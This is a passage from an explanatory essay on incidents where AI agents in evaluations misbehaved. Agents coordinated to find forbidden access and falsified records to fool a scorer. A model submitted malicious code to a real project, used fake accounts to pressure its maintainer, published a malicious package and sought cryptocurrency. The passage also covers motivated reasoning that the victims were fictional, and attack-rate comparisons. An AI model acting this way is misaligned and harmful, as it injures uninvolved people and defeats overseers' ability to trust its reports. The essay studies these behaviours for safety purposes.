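This is consistent with instrumental convergence, because survival is useful to an agent only while it helps with the goal. An agent has less reason to protect itself if others can carry on towards the same goal. But a group whose members don't mind being switched off would be hard to deter.

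A few careful agents also make little difference in a large group. Suppose that 500 agents each independently have a 1 percent chance of looking for a forbidden way in. The chance that at least one looks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The agents at OpenAI did not decide independently, because as soon as one had found a way in, it told the others.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents were leaving one another messages in June, and on 4 July their heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the system the agents had misused and erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within a day the new agents were also in contact with one another.

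Most of the attackers were copies of one unusually persistent model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not meant for release. About 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long records, and could not rule out that it gave a misleading account of the other attackers. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

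### A real person or a character in the exercise

The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. It had run a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with several models, and found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that it had not told them to stay off the internet.

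In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters that the designers of the exercise had invented. If it really believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, and its attack would tell us little about how it treats people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

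An agent on a long task regularly writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed the misleading words. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while a simulator made up the replies from the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, the researchers put the model in the same situation and asked it about the maintainer.

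With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or at least prepared the next step, in all 25 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but most of the other models in this experiment often did so in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed.

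The researchers then added a section to the summary headed DO NOT ATTACK, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. They are right to find it concerning that the model attacked at all after such a plain instruction. Since sixteen pieces of evidence that the victim was real had made no difference to what it did, its restraint after the order seems to have come mainly from obedience, with little concern for the person it was attacking. People could not rely on that kind of restraint in an AI that no longer took orders from them.

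When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. It noted that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Sometimes it cited the 2026 date as evidence, though Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the job, but their evidence for this is indirect.

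Anthropic found similar behaviour in four other incidents, in which a faulty setup had connected its models to the real internet during security exercises. It first said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later decided that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It also searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Nobody had given it the goal of acquiring money, but money would have helped it get the flag.

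There were also signs of restraint. Another Anthropic model, an internal one, stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. When Anthropic replayed the situation, though, the model usually went on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, apparently because it thought the exercise allowed this. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that it had no permission.

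### How much the models differ

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
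|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

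GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it thought an attack would be difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might attack more often. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but a model with a true attack rate of 1 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models is large, but the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at recognising a test, or both. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that its tools' replies were fake, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

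The results also depend on the exercise. When Anthropic recreated the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, far more often than in the institute's exercises, but only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

In the institute's exercises, attacks became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. They also became more common from Claude Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, but less common in later Claude models.

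So more capable models do not always seem more likely to disregard limits. In a separate analysis of its security tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. It concluded that the rate depends a good deal on how developers train the model, which gives them some control over it, though they could easily get the training wrong.

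### What was at stake for the agents

All these agents were trying to capture a flag, win at chess or get a passing mark. Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to escape oversight. The Hugging Face agents went further and tried to falsify their records, but they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and seldom reasoned about deceiving people. The harm they did was a by-product of a task people had given them.

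Security exercises are also unusual because the model is instructed to attack something. Anthropic thinks the same misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their results may not apply to other situations.

None of the agents had any prospect of controlling the world, so the ones that misbehaved are easier to draw conclusions from than the ones that behaved well. If a model will harm a stranger to get a flag, just after calling that stranger real, there is little reason to expect it to be more considerate when the prize is much bigger.

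It is harder to say what the well-behaved models would do, because that depends on how much they wanted the flag. If Opus 5.5 wanted almost nothing except to finish the exercise, its refusal to attack a stranger shows that it gave a lot of weight to the harm or to the rules. If it cared little about the flag, a very slight concern would have been enough to make it refuse. The test could not be used to distinguish between these cases.
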